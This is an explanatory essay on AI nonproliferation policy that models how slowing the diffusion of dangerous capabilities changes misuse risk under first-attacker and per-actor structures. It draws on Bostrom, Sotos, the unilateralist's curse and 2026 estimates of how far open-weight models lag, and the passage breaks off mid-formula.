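# First-attacker and per-actor risk: what slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities buys

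## What are the first-attacker and per-actor structures?

Some AI capabilities could help people do great harm. A model that finds exploitable flaws in software is useful to thieves as well as defenders, and one that explains laboratory work to a student could also explain it to a terrorist. Governments and AI companies therefore restrict who may use certain models, whether anyone may publish them, and who may buy the chips used to train them.

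Such restrictions usually slow the spread of a capability without stopping it. The main reason, which the policy analyst Helen Toner gives in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that once one developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most.

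A restriction mostly delays the spread of a capability, and the value of that delay depends on how harm changes with the number of people who have the capability. In a *first-attacker structure*, the first malicious actor to gain the capability determines almost all of the outcome, and later holders add little risk. In a *per-actor structure*, expected harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of holders and how long they hold the capability.

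### A restriction that leaks

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos only to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it thought the model was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with some safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

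Suppose a thousand groups could carry out some attack if they had a certain model. A restriction keeps 990 of them from getting it for a year, but the other ten get it immediately. How much does the delay help?

If one of the ten groups wants to launch a devastating attack and does so in the first month, delaying the other 990 by a year achieves almost nothing, because they had no part in the outcome. Suppose instead that the restriction and the leak are the same, but every group has the same small chance of committing a limited attack in any given year. The restriction then removes 99 per cent of that year's expected harm, and the leak hardly matters.

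A *capable actor* is a person or group able to carry out a given attack, whether or not they want to. The definition excludes motive because people who could attack may not want to. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos, for example, reportedly used it to build simple websites, though a single anonymous account of one group is weak evidence of what the next group would do. The *diffusion curve* shows the number of capable actors at each point in time, and the area under it is the number of *actor-years*. Ten actors who hold a capability for one year add up to ten actor-years, as does one actor who holds it for ten years.

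The *attack rate*, written λ, is the expected number of successful attacks per capable actor per unit of time. The average includes the great majority of capable actors, who would never attack anyone. A *terminal attack* is one so destructive that later attacks no longer matter to the total. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing one can raise the diffusion curve very quickly, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

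First-attacker risk resembles arson in a dry forest, where one arsonist can burn all of it and a second who arrives the next day finds nothing left to burn. Drunk driving has the per-actor structure. Each drunk driver adds a separate risk of a crash, and one crash does not prevent others, so a city that halves the number of drunk drivers can expect to roughly halve the crashes they cause.

### Severity and the attack rate

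How bad one attack is and how likely each holder is to attack are separate questions, so catastrophic attacks need not follow the forest pattern, nor lesser ones the traffic pattern. If the arsonist were replaced by hikers who each had a one-in-a-million chance of dropping a lit match, a fire would be just as destructive, but a ranger who turned away half the hikers would roughly halve the chance of one.

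The table below applies this to the thousand groups. Each cell compares the year under the leaky restriction (ten capable actors) with the same year under no restriction (a thousand), assuming attacks are independent and occur at a constant rate.

| | λ = 0.001 (one attack a year per thousand capable actors) | λ = 1 (one attack a year per capable actor) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attacks, whose harms add up | 0.01 expected attacks instead of 1 | 10 expected attacks instead of 1,000 |
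| Terminal attack | 1% chance instead of 63% | more than 99.99% in both cases |

Only the bottom right cell has a first-attacker structure. There, the first ten holders are enough to reach *saturation*, the point at which an attack is so likely that additional capable actors hardly raise its probability. People tend to misjudge the bottom left cell. An attack there would be as terrible as in the cell beside it, but most holders don't attack in a given year, so keeping the capability from 990 of them lowers the chance of disaster from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

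Limiting access can reduce the risk even if a determined attacker exists. Suppose exactly one of the thousand groups would attack as soon as it could, and the ten that slip through are a random sample. The chance that the determined group is among them is 1 per cent. Leaks may favour determined groups, however, which would make the chance higher.

The table covers only one year. When the restriction ends, all thousand groups have the capability, and at the lower attack rate a terminal attack would follow after about a year on average. The restriction postpones the disaster and prevents it only if something else changes in the meantime.

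Toner describes an argument that she says is common among people who work on AI safety. The argument is that advanced AI will make massively harmful attacks easier, the world contains enough bad actors that some will try, nobody can reliably stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic, so only a strict regime against the spread of such models will be enough. Toner accepts everything except the conclusion. The premises support the claim that somebody will attack once the capability is widespread, but they leave open whether one of the first few holders will. If one of the first few will attack, delaying the spread is worth much less.

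### Where the distinction comes from

Economists have studied a version of this problem in public goods, which a whole community shares. They traditionally assumed *summation*, where the amount available to all is the sum of what each member provides. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue a single, overwhelmingly important prize and any of them might secure it.

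Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city under siege. The city's defence may depend on the combined effort of everyone who builds the wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the highest one.

For dangerous capabilities, the shared good is restraint. If a single attack would ruin everything, the community is only as safe as its least restrained capable actor, which is the weakest-link rule. From the attackers' side, the same situation is a best shot, since any one of them can secure the outcome. If harms add up, the rule is summation. Hirshleifer's rules for combining individual actions apply here, but his conclusions about how far people will underprovide a good they all value do not apply to someone who wants the harm.

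In Varian's analysis, a weakest-link system also becomes less reliable as members join if they differ in how hard they find it to make an effort, because each newcomer may be weaker than all the existing members. So the number of holders still matters under this rule until somebody bad enough has joined.

Intermediate cases are possible too. In a short correction under the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

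X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I

Here X is the amount available to the community of I members, and x₁ is the smallest contribution. The formula is a plain sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if w₁ is one and the rest are zero. Weights that decline gradually fall between the two, and correspond to attacks where the first does most of the damage and later ones still do some.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

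In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. He hypothesised that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and at governing together. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

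The argument relies on Bostrom's *apocalyptic residual*, the small number of actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. A Type-1 vulnerability, in his terms, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these actors make devastation extremely likely. His examples cover both first-attacker and per-actor structures, though readers often take the idea to be purely about the first attacker.

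In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Each bomb ruins one city, so the total harm depends on how many people use one. Civilisation falls because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, without needing to coordinate. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent, but a single release can kill billions. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He thinks a nuclear device that took the same five people a year to build might not endanger civilisation at all.

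Bostrom's argument depends on somebody being willing to attack, as well as on how severe an attack would be. As examples of willing actors, he points to Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995) and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to.

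One of Bostrom's estimates seems to count against slowing diffusion. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require, and the number could vary by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of destroyers helps only if the number required falls between the old number and the new one. A factor of two spans about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 6 per cent of a range of five orders. The same arithmetic applies to restrictions on access, because halving the number of capable actors at random would also halve the number who are both able and willing.

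But the estimate is based on a guess about the spread of possibilities, and it applies to a world where the capability has already reached a large population. Bostrom is more hopeful about the first few years, when a technology may still require special equipment and training. He argues that if only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory can use it, screening applicants more closely could make a real difference. He adds that even a one-month delay could be important if a technology carries a significant risk each month until defences are in place.

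### "It only takes one"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the research organisation Center for AI Safety, makes the plainest case that a single individual suffices. It argues that when many actors have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". It also applies this reasoning to recklessness. If several research teams hold a model that could help to design bioweapons, the team least worried about the risk decides whether it is released, because one release is enough. This weakest link in the decision to publish determines how fast the capability spreads, but it does not show that one of the new holders will attack.

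In its discussion of bioterrorism, the survey instead describes a per-actor structure. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and states that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with those skills and that access. AI assistants could raise that number, and the risk with it, by orders of magnitude.

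The two claims are compatible, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not spell out how. One attacker may be enough to cause the pandemic, while the chance that such an attacker exists still rises with every holder. That chance can rise in proportion to the number of holders only while it is small, since a risk of 20 per cent cannot grow tenfold. The survey's multiplication by orders of magnitude makes sense only if the average attack rate among today's 30,000 is very low, so the first holder is not decisive there.

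### Three ways to slow diffusion

"Slowing the spread" can mean three different changes to the diffusion curve. (Measures that reduce harm at a given level of diffusion, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, treat as a separate and complementary approach, leave the curve where it is.)

- **Postponing the first access** moves the whole curve to a later date. A developer can do this by not building a capability yet, or by letting nobody outside use it.
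- **Slowing the spread after the first access** makes the curve climb more gently. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services and check who their customers are.
- **Lowering the final number of holders** brings down the level at which the curve flattens out. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored firms should supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that most laboratories never own a synthesis machine.

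With the thousand groups, delaying everyone by a full year saves 1,000 actor-years. The leaky restriction, which lets ten through, saves 990. Cutting the final number to 500 saves 500 actor-years every year for as long as the cut lasts, so its total exceeds both after two years. In a per-actor structure, these figures are a fair guide to the harm avoided.

They are no guide if the ten early holders include a group ready to commit a terminal attack. In that case, postponing first access delays the disaster by a year, and slowing the later spread achieves almost nothing. A lower final number of holders helps only if it excludes every group that would attack.

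Nuclear weapons show that the number of actors who eventually get a dangerous capability can be kept low. Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states more than seventy years after Hiroshima, thanks partly to treaties and partly to the difficulty of producing fissile material. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and Toner expects indefinite limits on access to a fixed capability to become more invasive and less effective as that capability gets cheaper. She still favours limited delays, which leave time to prepare defences.

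## When does slower spread lower the risk?

Both structures follow from one model. Let N(t) be the number of capable actors at time t. Suppose each attacks successfully at an average rate λ, independently of the others, and each attack does damage D. The effect of slower spread then depends on whether a second attack adds to the harm.

### One model, two structures

In a short stretch of time Δt, the actors commit λN(t)Δt attacks on average. Adding up all the stretches gives λA, where A is the number of actor-years. If attacks can recur and their harms add up, then

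expected harm = D × λ × A

Each actor-year removed saves Dλ, no matter how many actor-years remain. This is the per-actor structure in its pure form.

With a terminal attack, all that matters is whether anybody attacks at all. The chance that nobody does so in one short stretch is about 1 − λN(t)Δt. To get through the whole period, the world has to get through every stretch in turn, so these chances multiply. As the stretches shrink, their product approaches exp(−λA), where exp is the exponential function. Therefore

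chance of at least one attack = 1 − exp(−λA)

and the expected harm is D times that chance.

The two formulas give almost the same answer when λA is small. At λA = 0.1, for example, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5 per cent. The risk of a terminal attack therefore has a per-actor structure as long as such an attack remains unlikely.

The formulas part ways as λA grows. Removing one actor-year lowers the chance of an attack by

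λ × exp(−λA)

The first factor is the per-actor value, or what the removal would be worth if attacks were repeatable. The second is the probability that nobody else would have attacked. Keeping a capability from someone for a year prevents a terminal attack only if that person would have attacked during the year and nobody else would have attacked anyway.

Saturation means that second factor shrinks towards zero. This happens gradually, but λA = 3 is a convenient marker, because the chance of an attack is then 95 per cent and removing one actor-year lowers it by only a twentieth as much as at the start. If capable actors commit one attack per thousand actor-years, they reach that point after 3,000 actor-years, such as 3,000 actors for one year or 100 actors for thirty.

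### Two years of fast and slow spread

Suppose no one has a capability at first, and ten actors gain it each month for 24 months. The diffusion curve is a straight line that ends at 240 actors, and the area under it is 24 × 240 / 2 = 2,880 actor-months. A restriction that halves the speed of spread, to five actors a month, halves the area to 1,440 actor-months.

The table gives worked examples for two attack rates. Capable actors commit one successful attack per 10,000 actor-months at λ = 0.0001 a month, and one per 500 at λ = 0.002.

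| | 10 new actors a month | 5 new actors a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repeatable attacks, λ = 0.0001 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| Chance of at least one attack, λ = 0.0001 | 25.0% | 13.4% |
| Expected repeatable attacks, λ = 0.002 | 5.76 | 2.88 |
| Chance of at least one attack, λ = 0.002 | 99.7% | 94.4% |

At the lower rate, slower spread nearly halves the chance of an attack. At the higher rate, it lowers the chance by only about five percentage points, because somebody will probably attack even within 1,440 actor-months.

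If the attacks are repeatable, however, slower spread prevents half of them at either rate. On average, that is almost three attacks at the higher rate and a seventh of an attack at the lower. The restriction therefore prevents the most repeatable harm at the higher rate, even though it barely lowers the chance of at least one attack there.

Saturation also weakens large cuts less than small ones. At the higher rate with fast spread, removing one actor-month has only 0.3 per cent of its per-actor value. If each of the 1,440 actor-months saved had only that value, the risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points, but it actually falls by 5.3. Each actor-month removed makes it a little less likely that somebody else would have attacked anyway, so the next removal lowers the risk by more.

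Halving the actor-years lowers the chance of a terminal attack by at most 25 percentage points, from 75 per cent to 50. In this example, the reduction is largest when the attack rate is about 0.0005 per actor per month. At much lower rates there is little risk to remove, and at much higher rates an attack is likely even with the slower spread.

Usually nobody knows the attack rate. Suppose a government thinks the two rates in the table are equally likely. It should work out the chance of an attack at each rate and then average the two, which gives a fall from 62.4 per cent to 53.9, or 8.5 points. If it averaged the rates first and put the result into the formula, it would get a fall from 95 per cent to 78 and think the restriction twice as useful as it is. That method treats the rate as if it varied from one holder to another, when the uncertainty is about a single rate that applies to all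 of them.

Slower spread also lengthens the wait for the first attack. With g new actors a month, the number of actor-months after t months is gt²/2. The median wait is the time at which the chance of an attack reaches one half, so that λgt²/2 equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Solving for t gives

median wait = √(1.39 / λg)

Halving g lengthens this wait by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. The wait doesn't double, because holders keep arriving during the extra time. At the lower attack rate, the wait goes from 37 months to 53, and at the higher rate, from 8.3 months to 11.8. The same proportional increase therefore adds more months at the lower attack rate.

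### Constant and growing numbers

If the number of holders never changes, the model needs only two parameters. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, considers E entities that could each end civilisation, each with the same probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P) raised to the power Ey. For small P, this puts the median survival time at about

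0.7 / (E × P) years

If each capable actor poses the same small, independent risk every year, halving the number of actors doubles the median time until one of them causes a collapse. If 3,000 molecular biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing civilisation each year, the median would be 231 years. With 30,000, it would be 23 years.

To estimate roughly how many such people exist, Sotos used PubMed, the database of biomedical research. About 180,000 people wrote five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be 3.8 years.

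Sotos concedes that this count is a loose proxy. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is a long way from being able to build a pathogen that ends civilisation, and an attack might also cost more money than most scientists have. Sotos assumed the one-in-a-million figure and suspects it is too low.

Later experience points mildly the other way. Civilisation has lasted more than ten years since the count ended, and with a median of 3.8 years the chance of that was about one in seven. This suggests that fewer people had the capability than the figures imply, or that they were more restrained, though if civilisation had ended, nobody would be around to record it.

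Sotos uses the model to argue that a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, would add little to the danger if many people could already end civilisation. He counts it as one more entity able to do so. The 3,001st such entity shortens civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days, and the 30,001st by less than seven hours, because the reduction is inversely proportional to the square of the number of existing entities. A machine with a hundred times a biologist's yearly probability of ending civilisation would add only as much risk as a hundred more biologists.

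Saturation explains part of the drop from 28 days to seven hours. In another of Sotos's examples, 3,000 unrestrained biologists make collapse 99 per cent likely within twenty years, so a newcomer can add at most one percentage point to that risk. But most of the drop comes from how he measures the loss. A newcomer shortens the median by a fraction 1/(E + 1), and the median is already ten times shorter when there are ten times as many people.

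Over a single year, the newcomer adds nearly the same risk in both worlds, 0.997 in a million with 3,000 biologists and 0.970 in a million with 30,000. So if the goal is to get through the year without an attack, keeping one person from the capability helps almost as much with 30,000 biologists as with 3,000. Cutting the number from 30,000 back to 3,000 would lengthen the median time to the first attack by more than two centuries.

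In an unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object to the assumption that the number of entities is constant. They argue that dangerous equipment gets cheaper, so the number of people who can obtain it grows exponentially. In their illustration, the number starts at one and grows by about 65 per cent a year, and each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that a catastrophe has occurred rises from 1.4 per cent in year 10 to 98.7 per cent in year 20. They call such a period a "dangerous decade".

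Their calculation multiplies the final number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as if all of them had been there from the beginning. The draft contains a query about whether this formula is right. The area under the curve of actors over time is much smaller, because most actors arrive late. Using that area gives a risk of 0.3 per cent in year 10 and 36 per cent in year 20. The risk still climbs steeply, but later, from 2 per cent in year 14 to 96 per cent in year 24.

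Shovelain and Turchin also notice that making each actor ten times less dangerous moves their curve by only about five years. Likewise, a restriction that kept the number of actors at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been at every date would gain 4.6 years, and one that kept it at half would gain 1.4 years.

Slowing the growth rate lengthens the wait much more. If the number of actors grew exponentially at half the rate, the median wait would rise from 21 years to 39. So a claim that a measure "halves the spread" is hard to interpret without the shape of the curve. It could mean half as many actors at each date or half the growth rate, and under exponential growth these have very different effects.

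### Actors who are not equally dangerous

So far every capable actor has had the same attack rate. Now let λᵢ be the attack rate of actor i, and let tᵢ be the time for which that actor holds the capability during the period. The same reasoning as before gives

chance of at least one attack = 1 − exp(−Σλᵢtᵢ)

where Σ means the sum over all actors. An actor with three times the usual rate counts as three ordinary actors. Sotos derives the same rule for yearly probabilities, where it is a good approximation as long as nobody's probability is above about 0.1.

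This makes it possible to state exactly when the first-attacker claim is true. Divide the sum into S₁, the part that comes from the earliest holders, whom a restriction fails to reach, and S₂, the part that comes from everyone else. A restriction that shut out all the later holders for the whole period would lower the chance of an attack by

exp(−S₁) × (1 − exp(−S₂))

This is the most that slowing the later spread could achieve. It is a small part of the total risk if S₂ is tiny compared with S₁, so that the earliest holders contribute nearly all of the sum, or if S₁ is so large that exp(−S₁) is close to zero, so that the earliest holders alone bring the risk close to its maximum. The first-attacker claim needs at least one of these conditions to hold. Otherwise, the later holders still account for a good part of the risk, even though a single attack would end everything.

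One high-risk actor can add more to the total risk than thousands of low-risk ones. Sotos works out a variation in which a civilisation-ending plague costs a billion dollars to make, which 2,755 people and families could afford at the time. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the plague, civilisation's median survival time is 251 years. If one of them has a 15 per cent chance per year instead, the median falls to 4.2 years.

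That one billionaire then accounts for 98 per cent of the sum. Keeping the capability from the other 2,754 for ever would lengthen the median by less than a month, while keeping it from that one would restore the median to 251 years. If a single entity has P = 1, civilisation is certain to end within a year, whoever else has access.

A determined attacker such as the billionaire proves the first-attacker claim only if he is among the first to get the capability. If a restriction delays his access from the tenth year to the twentieth, nearly all of its benefit comes from that delay.

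Often nobody can tell in advance which new holders will attack. Suppose one in a thousand will attack immediately and the rest never will. The chance of an attack is 21 per cent if there are 240 new holders over two years, and 11 per cent if there are 120.

Determined attackers who appear at random therefore produce something close to a per-actor structure, except that the risk depends on how many people ever gain the capability and hardly at all on how long they have it. A six-month delay leaves the final risk unchanged if the same 240 people eventually gain the capability.

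The weights in the sum may also shift as a technology gets easier to use. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who should we fear more*, model a biological attack as a chain of necessary steps that actors of very unequal power carry out. They find that a powerful actor is the more likely cause of an event, even though there are far more weak actors, and that weak actors become a more likely cause as the number of steps falls. A danger that comes from a few strong groups today could later come from many weak ones, which would make slowing the later spread more important.

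### Actors who mean well

The chance that one of many people does something disastrous can be high even if none of them wants to do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider N agents who can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent cares only about the common good, estimates the step's true value V* with a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive.

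If V* is negative, the probability that a given agent wrongly thinks it positive is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula is the same as for the first attack, but with errors of judgement in place of malice. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent with four agents and 95 per cent with eighteen.

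The curse is strongest among well-meaning agents when a bad step looks nearly good, and it weakens quickly as the step gets worse. At a true value of −3, a given agent misjudges the step only about once in 740 times. With eighteen agents, the chance that at least one misjudges it is 2.4 per cent, and the risk still grows almost in proportion to their number.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, they write, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine the *Progressive* believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made one in 1859 when he had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia because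 he thought a few could do little harm.

Unlike attackers, agents who care about the common good have a reason to become more cautious as their number grows. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents would not simply follow their own impressions. If everyone else did, a single agent's decision to act would matter only when all the others had held back, and their restraint is evidence that the idea is bad.

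Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reliably reason this way, so they also recommend deferring to laws, customs or a majority vote. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which led to guidelines for the work.

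If these remedies succeed, p falls as N rises, and the risk grows more slowly than in the formula. They may help with a developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model, but they do nothing about a terrorist, who would not be deterred by learning that everyone else thinks the attack is a terrible idea.

The formula also applies to accidents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes a hypothetical planet of ten billion people, only 500 of whom have access to a "doomsday button". If each of the 500 had a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them did. A restriction that screened out only malicious people would not reduce this risk.

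### What postponement is worth

Suppose a restriction delays every holder by a year and then ends, and the number of holders later settles at the same level it would have reached anyway. If holders can attack repeatedly, the delay permanently lowers the total number of attacks. The reduction equals the number of attacks that the final group of holders would carry out in a year.

Slower spread may not lower the long-run risk of a terminal attack. As long as some people hold the capability and their attack rates stay above a fixed positive level, the number of actor-years grows without limit and exp(−λA), the probability of no attack, falls towards zero. An attack is then certain eventually, however slowly the capability spreads, unless something stops λA from growing, such as defences that catch up.

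Cooper applies this reasoning to the whole galaxy in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations, though we would expect them if there is nothing special about the Earth. Cooper proposes that every species that reaches the space age soon learns to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and destroys itself when "some individual" designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

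That sounds like a first-attacker structure, but in the model a galaxy can lose its civilisations without an unusually determined individual, because very small individual risks are enough if they last long enough. With Sotos's 3,000 biologists each posing a one-in-a-million risk per year, half of all civilisations would survive for 231 years, about one in a thousand for 2,300 years, and one in 10²⁴ for 18,500 years.

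The weak point is that these conditions have to last in every civilisation. Sotos holds the number of people and their yearly probability of attacking constant, and treats their decisions as independent. Cooper's conclusion needs similar conditions everywhere, since it fails if even a few civilisations eliminate the danger before it destroys them.

Delaying the end of civilisation can be worth a great deal even if that end is certain. At today's population, each year of delay adds about eight billion person-years of life. In Sotos's example, most of today's children would probably live to see civilisation collapse if 30,000 people were able to end it, but most would die of something else first if only 3,000 were. For those children, the smaller number is almost as good as safety, although civilisation would still end eventually.

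Someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives in the very long run would value delay only for the chance that something ends the danger in the meantime.

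## Whom do restrictions delay?

Suppose 1,010 actors would together make ten attacks a year with some capability. A restriction delays 1,000 of them from getting the capability by six months, but the other ten get around it immediately. The average delay across all 1,010 is just under six months.

If every actor attacks at the same rate, the restriction prevents about five attacks. But if the ten who get through account for 90 per cent of the attacks, the 1,000 who have to wait would have made only one attack a year between them, and the restriction prevents half an attack.

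In general, the number of attacks avoided is Σλᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the delay for actor i. The average delay is enough to calculate this only if delay and dangerousness are unrelated. In the unequal case, a restriction that delayed only the ten would prevent 4.5 attacks, even though the average delay across all actors would be less than two days.

The contrast is sharper for a terminal attack. Without the restriction, the chance of one within six months is 99.3 per cent. The restriction lowers it to 4.8 per cent if all actors are equally dangerous, but only to 98.9 per cent if the ten account for 90 per cent of the attack rate, because the earliest holders alone then bring the risk close to its maximum.

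The calculation so far assumes that the ten get past the restriction immediately. Suppose instead that each needs a random time to steal the model or find another one. In the unequal case, the restriction then prevents 1.2 attacks if this takes a month on average, 2.4 if it takes three months, and 4.0 if it takes a year. With a one-year average, most of the ten still have no model when the restriction ends. The objection that determined actors will get the model anyway is therefore weak without an estimate of how long that will take.

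### Why a capability gets cheaper

One way round a restriction is to train an equivalent model, which keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

Two trends explain most of the fall. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together they would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years, close to the 200-fold drop in the example.

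Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that an investment of i dollars buys as

p = f(i)

where f improves over time. For a fixed p, the necessary investment falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the *access effect*. For a fixed i, performance rises, which is the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders benefit from it too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older ones spread.

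However, latecomers who reach the level of capability an attack requires still have it even if the leaders are far beyond that level by then, though the leaders' better models may help with defence.

Under the access effect, actors gain a capability roughly in order of wealth. If costs fell 3.6-fold a year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget could reproduce a model after 1.8 years, and one with a thousandth of it after 5.4 years. These figures are rough because they extend a trend from image classification to everything else. They also assume that everyone learns of the better algorithms, but OpenAI, which described GPT-2 in detail in 2019, published almost nothing in 2023 about how it built GPT-4. However, some specialised models needed little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language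 model from the same year.

Most people will never train a large model. They get one when somebody else publishes it, which happens much sooner than falling costs would let them train their own.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months since January 2026.

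The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tests of particular hacking skills, and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

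CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached similar figures for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about four months behind in cyber skills and about six months behind in overall capabilities.

Newer estimates fall in much the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted in December how many days open-weight models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

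The true gap may be wider. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and estimates that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies host open-weight models badly, which would lower their scores on private tests.

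The gap may also grow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months. The reasons were that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and that American developers had made *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one) harder. This is a press estimate, and Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a few weeks later, does not yet show a wider gap.

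For people with no other way to get the capability, the lag roughly indicates how long one company can delay them by withholding a model, so the six months in the opening example is realistic. But running a model is harder than downloading it, and the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year, so people who rely on such models may have to wait longer.

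GLM-5.2 still trailed a preview version of Mythos in CAISI's July 2026 test of building software exploits, reaching 21 per cent of the possible milestones against 57 per cent. Some commentators think these time gaps are already too short to matter, as Uren (2026) argued of restricted cyber releases a month before the test, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

### A model of withholding

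Holding back the public for five months achieves less if professional attackers have had an equivalent all along, and it does some damage if defenders had to wait as well. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem with three groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model.
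- **Opportunistic adversaries** attack mainly when access is easy.
- **Defenders** are the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software.

The developer can keep the model under its control, give selected defenders access before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries under a restriction find a substitute at a constant rate s, and defenders do so at a constant rate d. Each rate is the total across all the routes open to that group, including theft, leaks, distillation, access through a middleman and a rival's release. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each group also chooses how hard to look, and it looks harder if it values access more or can search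 more easily.

A restriction then gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when s is larger than d. (Commey discounts later time, but this does not change the condition.) If the developer publishes the model instead, the average capability that a group has gained t years later is

q × exp(−rate × t)

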